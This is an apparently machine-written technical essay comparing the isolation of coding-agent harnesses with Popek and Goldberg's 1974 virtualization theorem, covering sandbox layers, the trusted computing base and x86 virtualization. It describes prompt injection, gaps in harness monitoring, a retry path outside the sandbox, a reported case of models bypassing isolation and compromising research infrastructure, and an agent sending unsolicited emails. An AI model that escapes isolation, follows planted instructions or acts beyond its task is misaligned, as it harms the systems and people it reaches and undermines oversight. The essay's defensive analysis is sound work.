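# Formal isolation criteria for agent harnesses compared with classical virtualization theory

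## Agent harnesses and the layers beneath them

An agent harness is the software that runs a language model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and manages its context. The model itself only produces text. The harness sends it a request, performs the action described in the reply, feeds the result back and repeats until the task is over. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses that people use mainly for programming. They let a model edit files and run commands on a real computer.

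That raises the old problem of how to run a program that nobody fully trusts without giving it more access than its owner intended. Operating-system designers have worked on it since the 1960s, and some of their answers are exact. In 1974, for example, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg stated when a computer can host a virtual machine that behaves like the real hardware while a supervising program keeps control of its resources. Harnesses are much newer, and Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the word still has no settled definition, so any comparison has to start by choosing one.

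### What counts as a harness

The most usable definition so far comes from Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, who sets four conditions. A system is an agent harness if it meets all of them while the task is running:

1. It runs an agent loop, in which the model reasons, acts and observes, and each observation can change the next step.
2. It has a tool interface through which the model can alter something outside itself, such as a file. Read-only access is not enough.
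3. It manages context, meaning that it selects what enters and leaves the text the model sees according to the task. Cutting off old text when the window overflows does not qualify.
4. It has control mechanisms, at least one of which works whether or not the model cooperates.

Inline code completion does not qualify as an agent harness because it suggests text at the cursor and never acts on the project. A fixed pipeline that always retrieves, generates and formats does not qualify either, because nothing it observes can change the steps it takes. Six well-known coding tools do qualify, but Macedo concedes that this proves little, having picked them because they were already harnesses.

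Control is the condition most relevant to isolation, but a harness can satisfy it without containing the programs it runs. A cap on the number of tool calls is enough, as is a loop that reruns a project's tests and declares success only if they pass. Aider, a programming assistant for the terminal, qualifies through version control, which lets a person undo a change after the fact. None of these mechanisms stops a running program from reaching a file it should not reach. OpenHands, another of the six, does restrict access, because it executes its agents' commands in a sandbox, which is an enforced limit on what a running program can reach, at whatever layer the enforcement happens.

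Gertler and colleagues split the harness into eight components and separate sandboxing from permissions because each can fail without the other. A correctly isolated process can still destroy the work in its own workspace, which is a permission failure inside an intact sandbox. Once a process has escaped, no approval rule can return it to the sandbox.

### One request on its way down

When a person types "run the tests" to a coding agent, several programs handle the request between the user and the hardware. These programs differ a good deal in what they can observe and what they can block.

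First, the model returns text containing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, the shell) and supplies its arguments (the command that starts the tests). The model might decline to make the call, and its training and written instructions affect how often it does. But Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, note that instruction files only steer the model's output and that later text in the context can override them. They compare the model to an untrusted user and the agent's runtime to the kernel. The model's refusals are helpful, but they can't serve as an isolation boundary.

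Next the harness parses the tool call. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The harness compares the command with its rules, then runs it, rejects it or asks a person. This is the highest layer at which a program can refuse a command regardless of the model's output. The harness can use the conversation as well as the command to decide, but the command is only text describing an action that has not happened yet, and such text is hard to read correctly. Joshi catalogued 30 design decisions from building a harness called Crewroom. One of them, that a harness should approve a shell command only when it can read it exactly, is among those still unresolved or violated in Crewroom.

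After approval the harness starts a shell, a program that interprets command lines, and the shell starts the test runner. Each of these is a process, a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other processes. An ordinary shell refuses commands that it cannot parse or find, but it applies no security policy of its own. The harness does not inspect what runs from here on. The test suite may contain thousands of lines of code, some of which the agent may have written a minute earlier. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) notes that, in general, a control can check only the actions that cross the point where it sits. For instance, if a process keeps running after its tool call has returned, the harness does not check again for anything the process does later.

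The test runner still cannot open a file by itself and needs the operating system's kernel to do it. Processors have at least two modes. In supervisor mode, also called kernel mode, a program can execute every instruction, including those that control devices or change the layout of memory. In user mode, those privileged instructions do not work. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in supervisor mode. Applications run in user mode and have to request its services through system calls. On one family of processors, according to MIT's lecture notes *OS design* (2025), a special instruction switches the processor to supervisor mode and, in the same step, starts execution at a known point in the kernel's code, so the application does not choose where in the kernel execution begins.

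The kernel can refuse a file operation after checking the file's permissions and any further restrictions on the process, and coding harnesses rely on these checks for their sandboxes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation says that commands started by Codex, including test runners, inherit the same boundaries. Anthropic documents the same arrangement for shell commands in Claude Code. The kernel will block a write outside the permitted directories regardless of which line of test code attempted it.

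The sandbox's coverage of the agent depends on settings. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Claude Code's is off until someone turns it on, and it wraps only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic also documents a retry that reruns a failed sandboxed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person or a second model approves the retry, or it runs without approval. An administrator can disable it. When the retry is enabled, a program running above the kernel can allow an operation that the kernel blocked.

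The hardware is the lowest layer. If a user-mode program tries a privileged instruction, the processor traps, forcibly transferring control to the kernel. It also blocks access to any memory that the kernel has not mapped for that process. These checks are very hard to bypass directly, but the processor enforces whatever memory mappings it is given, and an attacker who controls the kernel can change them.

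Lower layers of the stack expose more of a command's effects but less of the reason for it. The harness has access to the command and the reason for it but not to most of what the command goes on to do, while the kernel handles nearly every effect without any information about what the user wanted. Toyoda and colleagues report the same trade-off in monitoring tools, where kernel-level records cover almost all of an agent's actions but lack the content of its requests.

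### Other things that can lie underneath

The plain stack has one kernel, and everything above it depends on that kernel. Engineers can change this in several ways, all of which involve a guest, the program being isolated. A guest may be a single test runner or a whole operating system.

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel, which restricts the files, network and other processes they can see. A user-space kernel such as gVisor runs between the guest and the host's kernel, and answers the guest's system calls itself instead of passing them all on. A virtual machine imitates a computer completely enough to run its own kernel, and a hypervisor is the program that creates and controls virtual machines (Popek and Goldberg call it a virtual machine monitor). If the tests run in a virtual machine, the hypervisor is one more program, below the guest's kernel, that can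 refuse an operation. A microkernel is a kernel reduced to a few mechanisms, with drivers and file systems running as ordinary user-mode programs. These categories overlap. For example, seL4, described in *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025), is both a microkernel and a hypervisor.

For security, these designs differ mostly in the size of their trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. The definition in the *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, is a little narrower and covers only the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. The wider definition is safer because it includes code such as a graphics driver, which enforces no policy but, if it runs in supervisor mode, can have a bug that undoes every policy on the machine. Heiser puts Linux at around 20 million lines of source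 code, with an estimated tens of thousands of bugs, and a well-designed microkernel at around ten thousand lines.

In the test run, if the harness's permission check is the only safeguard, the harness, the kernel and the processor must all work correctly. An operating-system sandbox reduces the damage from a misread command but still depends on the entire host kernel. With a virtual machine, isolation no longer depends on the guest's kernel, but it does depend on the hypervisor, its emulated devices and often a host kernel. Joshi excludes the model and everything it reads from the trusted base. A design that relies on the model's good behaviour adds the model back to that base.

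A small trusted computing base is easier to check but still needs checking. Assurance is the evidence that an isolation mechanism does what its makers claim. NIST's *Security Assurance* page collects several definitions, one of which includes the phrase "grounds for justified confidence". These grounds vary greatly in strength and may be a mathematical proof about the code, a set of tests, a certificate from an evaluator, or a long record of use with few escapes.

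### Three threats

Evidence of isolation that is good enough for one kind of agent can be worthless for another, depending on what the isolation is supposed to withstand.

An agent can make mistakes even when nobody attacks it. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, mentions drifting from the objective, misreading a tool's output and improvising a workaround. In one case with no attacker, a browsing agent met a "not found" message during a search, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) warns that several defences with good results against attackers may not prevent such errors, because their designers assumed an adversary.

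An agent can also be misled by text it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

A determined agent searches for ways past its limits, perhaps because of a planted instruction or because it will not give up on a task. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) designed a virtual-machine sandbox that treats the coding agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the cause of its hostility. This approach is familiar to operating-system designers. MIT teaches students in its notes to assume that user code is "actively malicious". The agent is a new kind of guest because it can fit that description even though nobody wrote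 it to do harm.

Gertler and colleagues relay OpenAI's account of a real case. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. The evaluations ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In preliminary experiments afterwards, a production harness and system prompt cut the models' measured propensity to compromise systems outside their task by more than 100-fold. That reduction is useful, but it concerns how often models try to compromise such systems, whereas a formal isolation criterion concerns what happens when one tries.

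A sandbox boundary that holds against an agent searching for gaps will also hold against one that runs into it by accident. But planning only for the determined agent is not enough, because harm can also occur inside the boundary. A test run that wipes the project directory, for example, may stay within every limit the sandbox sets. Similarly, a year in which approval prompts caught every mistake is little evidence that they would stop an agent looking for a command they don't cover. One of the definitions that NIST lists makes the same distinction, treating protection against unintentional errors and resistance to intentional penetration as separate requirements.

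### The question for each layer

Each layer can be judged by which formal criteria it meets and what evidence supports this. The candidate criteria fall into three families. Virtualization criteria require that a guest behave as it would on the real machine while its supervisor keeps control of the resources. Reference monitor criteria require that every access pass through a check that the guest cannot tamper with and that is small enough to verify. Information-flow criteria require that one party's actions have no effect on what another can observe. All three were developed for processors, users and programs, so it takes some work to say what corresponds to a guest, or to an instruction that needs supervision, when the untrusted party is a model that emits text.

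## What Popek and Goldberg proved in 1974

Of the three families, only the virtualization criteria began with a theorem about hardware. In the early 1970s, an IBM 360/67 could run several operating systems at once, each in its own virtual machine. Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10 could not host a virtual machine system because of a few details of its instruction set, though its designers had not intended this. Popek and Goldberg looked for a test that an engineer could apply to any processor, and they found one that requires little more than the processor's manual.

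Popek and Goldberg wanted a virtual machine to be "an efficient, isolated duplicate of the real machine". This is hard because an operating system's kernel is written to control the whole computer. It changes the processor's mode, decides which memory each application can use and handles every trap, and two kernels cannot both do this on one machine. The usual solution in 1974 was to run the whole guest, including its kernel, in user mode and reserve supervisor mode for the hypervisor. When the guest's kernel executes an instruction that user mode forbids, the processor traps. The hypervisor then safely reproduces the effect the instruction would have had on a real machine and lets the guest continue. Engineers call this trap-and-emulate, and it works only if the processor traps every time the hypervisor needs to intervene.

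### A computer reduced to four parts

The proof uses a simplified computer whose complete state at any moment is S = (E, M, P, R):

- E is the memory, a row of q numbered locations.
- M is the processor's mode, either s (supervisor) or u (user).
- P is the program counter, the address of the next instruction.
- R is the relocation-bounds register, a pair (l, b), where l is the location at which the running program's memory starts and b is the size of that memory.

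Every address passes through R in both modes. When a program refers to address a, the processor checks that a is smaller than b and that a + l lies within physical memory, and then uses location a + l. If either check fails, the processor raises a memory trap. With R = (500, 40), for example, address 7 refers to location 507, and address 40 is out of bounds.

An instruction i is a function that maps one state to another, written i(S₁) = S₂. Each of the four parts of a state can take only finitely many values, so the machine has finitely many states, and the proof relies on this.

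The paper defines a trap as an operation that stores the current values of M, P and R in location 0 and loads new ones from location 1, leaving the rest of memory unchanged. The new values normally put the processor in supervisor mode, give it access to all of memory and send it to the code that handles traps. That code can use the saved values to identify which instruction trapped and to resume the program later.

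### Privileged and sensitive instructions

Popek and Goldberg classify instructions in two independent ways, by whether they trap and by what they can affect.

The states (e, s, p, r) and (e, u, p, r) differ only in mode, which is supervisor in the first and user in the second. An instruction is privileged if, for every such pair in which no memory trap occurs, it traps in the user-mode state but not in the supervisor-mode state. An instruction that the processor skips in user mode without trapping is therefore not privileged. Popek and Goldberg suggest calling it a "user mode NOP", where NOP is the usual abbreviation for an instruction that does nothing.

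An instruction is control-sensitive if in some state it changes R or M without causing a memory trap. The standard example is loading a new value into R, which changes the memory the program can reach.

The definition of behavior-sensitive compares two runs of the same instruction. For the second run, the program's memory is copied x locations further along and its register changes from r = (l, b) to (l + x, b), so the program's addresses still lead to the same contents. The mode may also differ. The instruction is behavior-sensitive if the two runs can leave different contents in the program's memory or different program counters. The IBM 360/67 had an instruction that loaded a physical address, which depends on where the program sits. On the PDP-11/45, one of the move instructions formed its address from information that depended on the current mode.

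An instruction is sensitive if it is control-sensitive or behavior-sensitive. All others are innocuous. They make up most of any program and include arithmetic, comparisons, jumps, and moves within the program's own memory.

By design, an instruction is sensitive if even one state is troublesome, but privileged only if it traps in all of them.

### The hypervisor and the theorem

Popek and Goldberg describe the hypervisor as a control program with three parts, CP = (D, A, {vᵢ}).

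D is the dispatcher. Location 1 points to its first instruction, so every trap leads there, and it selects which of the other modules to call. A is the allocator, which assigns resources to guests. The dispatcher calls it whenever a guest attempts a privileged instruction that would change the guest's resources, such as loading R. The allocator must keep each guest's memory separate from the hypervisor's and avoid giving the same memory to two guests at once. The vᵢ are interpreter routines, one for each of the other privileged instructions, and each simulates the effect of its instruction on the virtual machine.

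The control program runs in supervisor mode and everything else runs in user mode. The guest's kernel still has to behave as if it were in supervisor mode, so the control program tracks which mode the guest would be in on a real machine.

Popek and Goldberg call a control program a virtual machine monitor if it has three properties, whatever program the guest runs:

- Efficiency: the hardware executes all innocuous instructions directly, with no intervention by the control program.
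- Resource control: the guest cannot affect the system resources available to it, which in this model means memory. Any attempt to do so invokes the allocator.
- Equivalence: the guest performs indistinguishably from how it would if the control program did not exist and the guest had the access to privileged instructions that its programmer intended. There are two exceptions, for timing and for the availability of resources.

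Their introduction gives a looser version of the list, in which efficiency only requires that a "statistically dominant subset" of instructions run directly. Resource control means that a guest cannot reach any resource the hypervisor did not explicitly allocate to it, and that the hypervisor can, under certain circumstances, regain resources it has already allocated.

The exceptions to equivalence exist because a hypervisor uses time and memory. Emulating an instruction takes longer than executing it, so a guest that depends on exact timing may behave incorrectly. The hypervisor also occupies memory that the guest might have requested. Popek and Goldberg handle the memory problem by comparing the virtual machine with a version of the real machine that has the same logic but less of certain resources.

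Theorem 1 states that one can build a virtual machine monitor for any conventional third-generation computer if its sensitive instructions are a subset of its privileged instructions. In the model, such a computer has two modes, a relocation mechanism, traps, and an instruction set general enough to look things up in a table. Nearly every large machine of the period had these features, so the subset condition was the only new requirement. An engineer can check it by listing the sensitive instructions and confirming that each one traps in user mode.

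### One instruction, worked through

Suppose a computer has 1,000 memory locations. The hypervisor fills locations 0 to 99, and the guest has locations 100 to 299. The guest's programmer wrote it for a machine with 200 locations numbered from 0. While the guest's kernel is running, it can access all of the guest's memory, so the real register holds (100, 200).

The kernel has put an application at locations 20 to 49 in the kernel's address space. To start the application, the kernel tries to load (20, 30) into the relocation-bounds register. The result depends on how the processor treats that instruction in user mode.

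| Processor's response in user mode | R afterwards | Location that address 5 now refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It traps, and the hypervisor emulates the load | (120, 30) | 125 | The application reads its own memory, as intended |
| It executes the load | (20, 30) | 25 | The guest reads the hypervisor's memory |
| It ignores the load | (100, 200) | 105 | The application runs with access to its kernel's memory |

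If the instruction traps, the hypervisor adds 100 to the starting point and leaves the size unchanged. If the processor executes the load without trapping, the guest can read and write locations 20 to 49, which all belong to the hypervisor, so resource control fails. If the processor ignores the load, the hypervisor is safe, but the guest no longer behaves as it would on a real machine and loses the protection between its kernel and its application.

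An instruction that only reads can also give a wrong result. After the correct emulation, the real register holds (120, 30). If the processor lets a user-mode program copy R into memory without a trap, the guest's kernel will read 120 where it stored 20. The guest gains no memory, but it can tell from the wrong value that another program occupies the machine's lowest addresses. The theorem therefore requires behavior-sensitive instructions to trap, as well as control-sensitive ones.

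After the trap, the hypervisor still has to check the request. Suppose the guest asks for (20, 300), which runs past the end of its 200 locations. Adding 100 and loading (120, 300) would open locations up to 419, some of which may belong to another guest. The hypervisor should instead load (120, 180), because the guest has only 180 locations from its location 20 onward. Address 180 then causes a memory trap because it is outside the bound. The same address would cause a memory trap on a real machine with 200 locations and R = (20, 300), because 180 + 20 is past the end of memory.

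### The proof

Of the three properties, resource control and efficiency are easy to prove, and equivalence is harder. Resource control holds because every instruction that could change the guest's resources is sensitive, therefore privileged, and therefore traps to the hypervisor. Efficiency holds because the hypervisor lets innocuous instructions run directly.

The proof starts with a map f from states of the real machine to states of the machine with a hypervisor. If the hypervisor occupies the first k locations, f moves each word of the guest's memory up by k, so that E′[i + k] = E[i]. It leaves P unchanged, sets the mode to u, and replaces R = (l, b) with (l + k, b). It also fills in the hypervisor's memory, including its record of the guest's simulated mode. In the example k is 100, so f turns (20, 30) into (120, 30) and moves the word in location 25 to location 125. The guest's address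 5 refers to that word on both machines.

A virtual machine is equivalent to the real one if, whenever the real machine starts in state S and halts in state S₂, the virtual machine starts in f(S) and halts in f(S₂). Popek and Goldberg compare the machines when they halt rather than after a fixed number of instructions, because the hypervisor may need many instructions to emulate one.

Popek and Goldberg first prove the result for single instructions. By definition, an innocuous instruction does not depend on the mode or the value of l. S and f(S) differ only in the mode, the starting point l and the memory outside the guest's reach, so the instruction has the same effect in both.

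The theorem assumes that every sensitive instruction traps. The trap leaves the guest's memory unchanged and saves P and R in location 0, and the hypervisor keeps a record of the simulated mode. The hypervisor therefore has everything that determines the instruction's effect, so the right interpreter routine can reproduce that effect.

This assumes that a correct routine exists for every privileged instruction. Popek and Goldberg prove this with a lookup table. The machine has finitely many states, so the table can list the state that the instruction leads to from each one, and the routine looks up the answer. The table only has to show that a correct routine is possible. It would be far too large to be practical, since a guest with only 50 eight-bit locations already has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible memory contents. Popek and Goldberg get around this by allowing the virtual machine to be as small as necessary,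 and remark that much simpler routines exist in all real cases.

Sequences follow by induction. Suppose the result holds for a sequence t, meaning that some corresponding sequence t′ on the virtual machine satisfies f(t(S)) = t′(f(S)). Now add one more instruction i, with its counterpart i′. Then

f(i(t(S))) = i′(f(t(S))) = i′(t′(f(S))).

The first step uses the result for a single instruction and the second uses the assumption about t. The result therefore holds for sequences of any finite length, which completes the proof.

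### Hypervisors inside hypervisors

In Theorem 2, Popek and Goldberg proved that a conventional third-generation computer can run a hypervisor inside a virtual machine, and so nest virtual machines, if it meets the condition in Theorem 1 and someone can write a hypervisor for it that does not depend on timing. The proof relies on the fact that a hypervisor is itself a program. Programs behave in a virtual machine as they would on the real one unless they depend on timing or run out of resources, so a hypervisor without timing dependencies also works there while resources last. Memory limits the depth of nesting. If a machine has 1,000 memory locations and each hypervisor uses 100, nine layers of hypervisors leave 100 locations for the innermost guest.

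Nesting also shows why equivalence needs its exceptions. Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, defines a perfect hypervisor as one that preserves every observable behavior of every program and adds no delay. No such hypervisor can exist on a finite machine. If one did, a guest could run a second copy of it, a third inside the second, and so on without limit. Each copy needs some memory, so at some depth either the next copy fails to start, which the guest can observe, or the hypervisor does extra work to hide the shortage, which adds delay.

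A bare machine would also run out of memory under this test, but one layer later. The guest can therefore detect either the space the hypervisor takes up or the time spent concealing it, both of which Popek and Goldberg exempted in 1974. Guri argues that the same reasoning covers containers and sandboxes. The result rules out a layer that no program could ever detect, but it does not show that every guest will notice the difference or that the difference is large.

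### The PDP-10 and hybrid monitors

The PDP-10 fails the condition of Theorem 1 because of the instruction JRST 1, which a kernel uses to return the processor from supervisor mode to user mode when it hands control to an application. The instruction changes the mode, so it is control-sensitive. But it does not trap in user mode, where it works as an ordinary jump, so it is not privileged.

In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel runs in user mode. When the kernel executes JRST 1 to start an application, the processor jumps to the application without trapping, so the hypervisor still records the guest as being in supervisor mode. If the application then attempts a privileged instruction, the hypervisor will emulate it as though the kernel had issued it. The hypervisor's memory stays safe, but any application can act as the guest's kernel.

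Popek and Goldberg noticed that JRST 1 causes trouble only when it starts from supervisor mode. They call an instruction user-sensitive if it is control-sensitive or behavior-sensitive in some user-mode state. They prove in Theorem 3 that a hybrid virtual machine monitor can be built if all user-sensitive instructions are privileged. A hybrid monitor runs the guest's applications directly but interprets every instruction in software when the guest is in simulated supervisor mode. The guest's kernel therefore never executes JRST 1 on the real processor, because the interpreter reads the instruction and records the change of mode.

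The PDP-10 meets this weaker condition, and Popek and Goldberg cite a 1969 hybrid system for it. A hybrid system preserves equivalence and resource control, but it loses efficiency whenever the guest's kernel is running, because interpreting an instruction is much slower than executing it.

In an early practical use of the theorem, researchers at UCLA evaluated a PDP-11/45 and then modified it so that it could host a virtual machine system.

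### x86

Microprocessor designers mostly overlooked the result. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* describes how they repeatedly released a processor that failed the condition, then corrected it in the next version. Motorola's 68000, for example, let user-mode programs read a sensitive status register without a trap. Its almost identical successor, the 68010, trapped the read.

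Intel's x86 family, which came to dominate personal computers and servers, went uncorrected for much longer. In *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine Monitor*, Robin and Irvine (2000) examined all of the Pentium's roughly 250 documented instructions and counted 17 that were sensitive but unprivileged, although their headings name 18. x86 has four privilege levels, with the kernel normally at level 0 and applications at level 3, so a virtual machine's kernel typically runs at level 3.

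Several of these instructions expose the state of the real machine. SGDT stores the contents of a register that points to one of the system's memory tables. The processor has only one such register, so a guest that reads it gets the hypervisor's or host operating system's value instead of its own. PUSH can copy the register whose lowest two bits hold the current privilege level. A kernel that checks those bits and finds 3 instead of 0 may stop.

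POPF is the best-known example. It loads a set of flags from memory, including one that controls whether the processor responds to device interrupts. A kernel clears that flag when it must not be interrupted. At level 3, POPF normally updates the arithmetic flags, leaves the interrupt flag unchanged, and does not trap. The guest's kernel then continues as if interrupts were off, and the hypervisor cannot detect that the kernel tried to turn them off. This is a real processor's version of the "ignored" row in the earlier table.

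The instructions that Robin and Irvine describe either make the guest misbehave or show it details of the real machine, but none gives it extra memory, so x86 fails mainly on equivalence. This is to be expected, because x86 operating systems already relied on user mode to keep applications out of each other's memory. Robin and Irvine still counted the exposure as a security problem, since one guest might read state that belongs to another.

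By then VMware was already selling virtual machines for x86. Its hypervisor translated the guest's kernel code into a safe version before running it, a dozen or fewer instructions at a time, instead of waiting for traps. Adams and Agesen describe this technique, called binary translation, in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization*. The translator copies most instructions unchanged, replaces instructions such as POPF with short sequences that act on a virtual set of flags, and keeps the translated code for reuse. Most application code can run directly, without translation.

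Adams and Agesen therefore argue that x86, though not "classically virtualizable" (virtualizable by trap-and-emulate alone), was virtualizable by Popek and Goldberg's criteria, since a hypervisor with a good translator has all three properties. This is right under the looser version of efficiency. The formal version requires the hardware to execute every innocuous instruction directly, but the translator has to rewrite some of them, such as returns from subroutines, because the translated code sits at different addresses.

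VMware's software hypervisor also had a weakness in resource control. Its translated code ran in the same address space as the hypervisor, and a hardware feature called segment limits kept the guest's code out of the hypervisor's part of that space. Intel's processors at the time lacked segment limits in 64-bit mode. Adams and Agesen, who call resource control "safety", acknowledge that on their own test machine the software hypervisor failed this Popek and Goldberg requirement.

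Hardware support arrived at about the same time. Intel's VT-x went on sale in late 2005, and AMD's AMD-V followed in 2006. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that both added explicit processor modes for running a guest and running the hypervisor. Intel calls them non-root and root mode, and *NecoFuzz* (2025) notes that they are independent of the older privilege levels. A guest's kernel can therefore run at level 0 in non-root mode. When it reads its privilege level, it finds the 0 it expects, while the hypervisor stays in control in root mode.

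On the new hardware, POPF in guest mode acts on a separate copy of the flags that belongs to the guest. The designers decided against making POPF trap because kernels execute it so often that the traps would have been too slow. A designer can thus satisfy the subset condition either by making a sensitive instruction trap or by giving the guest its own copy of whatever the instruction touches, so that the instruction is no longer sensitive.

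Satisfying the condition did not make the hypervisor fast. When Adams and Agesen compiled the Linux kernel, it took 265 seconds on the bare machine, 393 with binary translation and 484 with the new hardware support. A test that only created and destroyed 40,000 processes took 6.0, 36.9 and 106.4 seconds respectively. Each switch between guest and hypervisor was slow, and binary translation avoided many of them. These figures are for the first generation of the hardware, which did not yet help with virtualizing memory. "Efficiency" in the theorem concerns which instructions run directly, so a hypervisor can have that property and still run some workloads many times slower than normal.

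### Limits of the theorem

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a processor that fails it may still host virtual machines. Popek and Goldberg note that if the hypervisor sits at the top of memory and the guest at the bottom, the guest's addresses do not move, so location-sensitive instructions do no harm. Some instructions may also fall outside the strict definition of privileged but still trap whenever they would do damage, such as one that changes the bounds in R but, from user mode, can only reduce them.

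Binary translation later showed the same thing on a commercial scale. This point is easy to miss because Popek and Goldberg's conclusion refers to "necessary and sufficient conditions", contradicting their earlier discussion, and *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* presents the theorem as a rule that a processor must obey.

The model also omits input/output and interrupts, which Popek and Goldberg expected to be straightforward to add. Nearly forty years later, in *Formal virtualization requirements for the ARM architecture*, Penneman, Kudinskas and colleagues extended the model to include devices, interrupts, more registers and paged memory, in which a table maps each page of a program's memory separately. Theorem 1 survived unchanged, but paged memory required a new condition on the allocator: every address that the guest uses must either lead to the same data as it would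 on the real machine or cause a memory trap. Under this model, the ARMv7-A processor design, without its later virtualization extensions, fails badly because only the system call is privileged among the 17 kinds of sensitive instruction that Penneman and colleagues list in its main instruction set.

On many processors, a program controls a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses with the same load and store instructions it uses for everything else. Whether a store is sensitive therefore depends on its address. Making every load and store trap would satisfy the subset condition but ruin efficiency. Penneman and colleagues instead have the hypervisor mark the device addresses as off limits, so that only accesses to those addresses trap.

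Memory is the only resource in the original model. Popek and Goldberg left out processor time, and they note that a HALT instruction may therefore run directly. A guest could then stop the whole machine without violating resource control as they define it. They add that this would be unacceptable on a system where several virtual machines share the processor.

The theorem also doesn't cover timing, partly because the equivalence property makes an exception for it and partly because the model has no clock. Penneman and colleagues keep this restriction and note that the original model is also unsuited to studying how virtual machines on the same hypervisor affect each other. A hypervisor can therefore have all three properties and still let one guest learn something about another from how long operations take.

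For anyone judging a real system, the most important limit of Theorem 1 is that it is about processors. It guarantees that a correct hypervisor can exist, but not that any particular hypervisor is correct. The proof assumes that the interpreter routines work correctly and that the allocator never assigns the wrong memory. In the worked example, if the hypervisor loaded (120, 300) when the guest requested (20, 300), the guest could read its neighbor's memory even though the processor satisfies the theorem and every sensitive instruction traps.

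Modern hardware allows many such mistakes. To start a guest on an Intel processor, the hypervisor has to fill in a control structure that describes the guest's state, and *NecoFuzz*, a paper on testing hypervisors with generated inputs, calls the conditions for a valid state "highly complex". Showing that a given hypervisor handles them correctly takes a separate proof about its code or extensive testing.

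## Treating an agent as a guest: trapping and equivalence

For Popek and Goldberg, the guest was whatever software ran on the processor, and the processor's manual listed every instruction that software could use. Agents have no such manual, so researchers must choose which part of an agent is the guest before asking whether the agent's sensitive operations trap, and they have chosen differently.

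### Rival mappings

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a defence against prompt injection, applies virtualization to agents most literally. It treats the agent as the guest and each tool call as an instruction that traps. A second program, the visor, acts as the hypervisor and decides whether the call goes ahead.

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, the runtime to a kernel, tools to system calls, and the context to memory. They treat the model as wholly untrusted because attackers can trick it, much as they can trick a person into installing malware, and a kernel has to maintain its boundaries whether or not the user has been tricked. Existing software often doesn't follow this design. They studied assistants in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with third-party add-ons. In many of these, the model's output, the tools, the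 memory and the files all belong to one trust domain, so no part is separated from the rest as a kernel would be.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that a coding agent is already an operating system. It shares the host's resources among several activities, controls access to them through a fixed interface and keeps state between sessions. On this view, the model and its context are the processor. The title refers to ring 0, x86's most privileged level, because by default whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent.

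*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "metaphor conflict" and gives more examples. The AIOS system treats the model as an operating system's kernel, while ArbiterOS treats it as a "Probabilistic CPU" under a governor. The paper itself divides the whole stack into a probabilistic plane, where the model generates, and a deterministic plane, which handles scheduling and control.

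Whether the model is a user or a processor matters a great deal for isolation. Users are outside the trusted computing base, and the system should survive anything they type. The processor is inside it, and the 1974 theorem requires a processor that traps on every sensitive instruction in every state. A model acting as the processor would have to stop itself at each dangerous operation, whatever its context contained. No model does this reliably, so the condition fails. If the model is the guest, it doesn't have to meet this condition. The two camps agree on the remedy in practice, since Li and colleagues also conclude that enforcement has to be outside the model.

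### What traps under each choice

When the guest is the model, trapping needs no extra mechanism. A model's only output is text, so a tool call has no effect until the harness carries it out. Every sensitive operation therefore reaches the supervisor.

Trapping a request gives a harness less control than trapping an instruction gives a hypervisor. A hypervisor can work out the complete effect of an instruction it emulates, because one instruction changes a few registers or memory locations. When a harness traps and approves a shell command, such as the earlier one to run the tests, the command runs as a second guest whose system calls need not reach the harness at all.

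| Guest | How it acts | Supervisor | Does every action reach the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tool calls written as text | The harness | Yes, because the model cannot act in any other way |
| A program that a tool call started | System calls | The harness | No, unless a lower layer forwards them |
| The whole agent, inside a virtual machine | File and network operations that leave the machine | A monitor outside the machine | Yes, if there are no other channels out |

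The comparison between tool calls and system calls is also loose. Pirch and colleagues point out that on a conventional system almost any attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, with arguments of limited size and type. An agent can read the same file with any of several tools or shell programs, so a rule for one of them does little to restrict the others.

In the last row of the table, *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent, including its harness, tools and child processes, in a microVM, a virtual machine with few emulated devices that is built to start fast. To the monitor, which runs on the host, a tool call and a script the agent has just written look the same, because both arrive as file or network operations. The monitor sees paths, destinations and data but no tool names, so it has to infer more about what an operation is for. It also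 trusts the channel to the model's provider, which has to stay open for the agent to work.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary around the agent, its tools and its subagents (further agents it starts), and puts the supervisor in a second virtual machine. It builds on OpenShell, an Nvidia runtime in which a small broker process traps every network socket call the agent makes and forwards it to the supervisor. So system calls from an agent's programs can be trapped, but only by something below the harness.

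None of these designs covers an agent's answer to its user, which is text that a person may act on rather than a tool call or a file operation. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by such text from their threat model.

### AgentVisor step by step

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize a message that contains a planted instruction to forward it to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, AgentVisor proceeds as follows.

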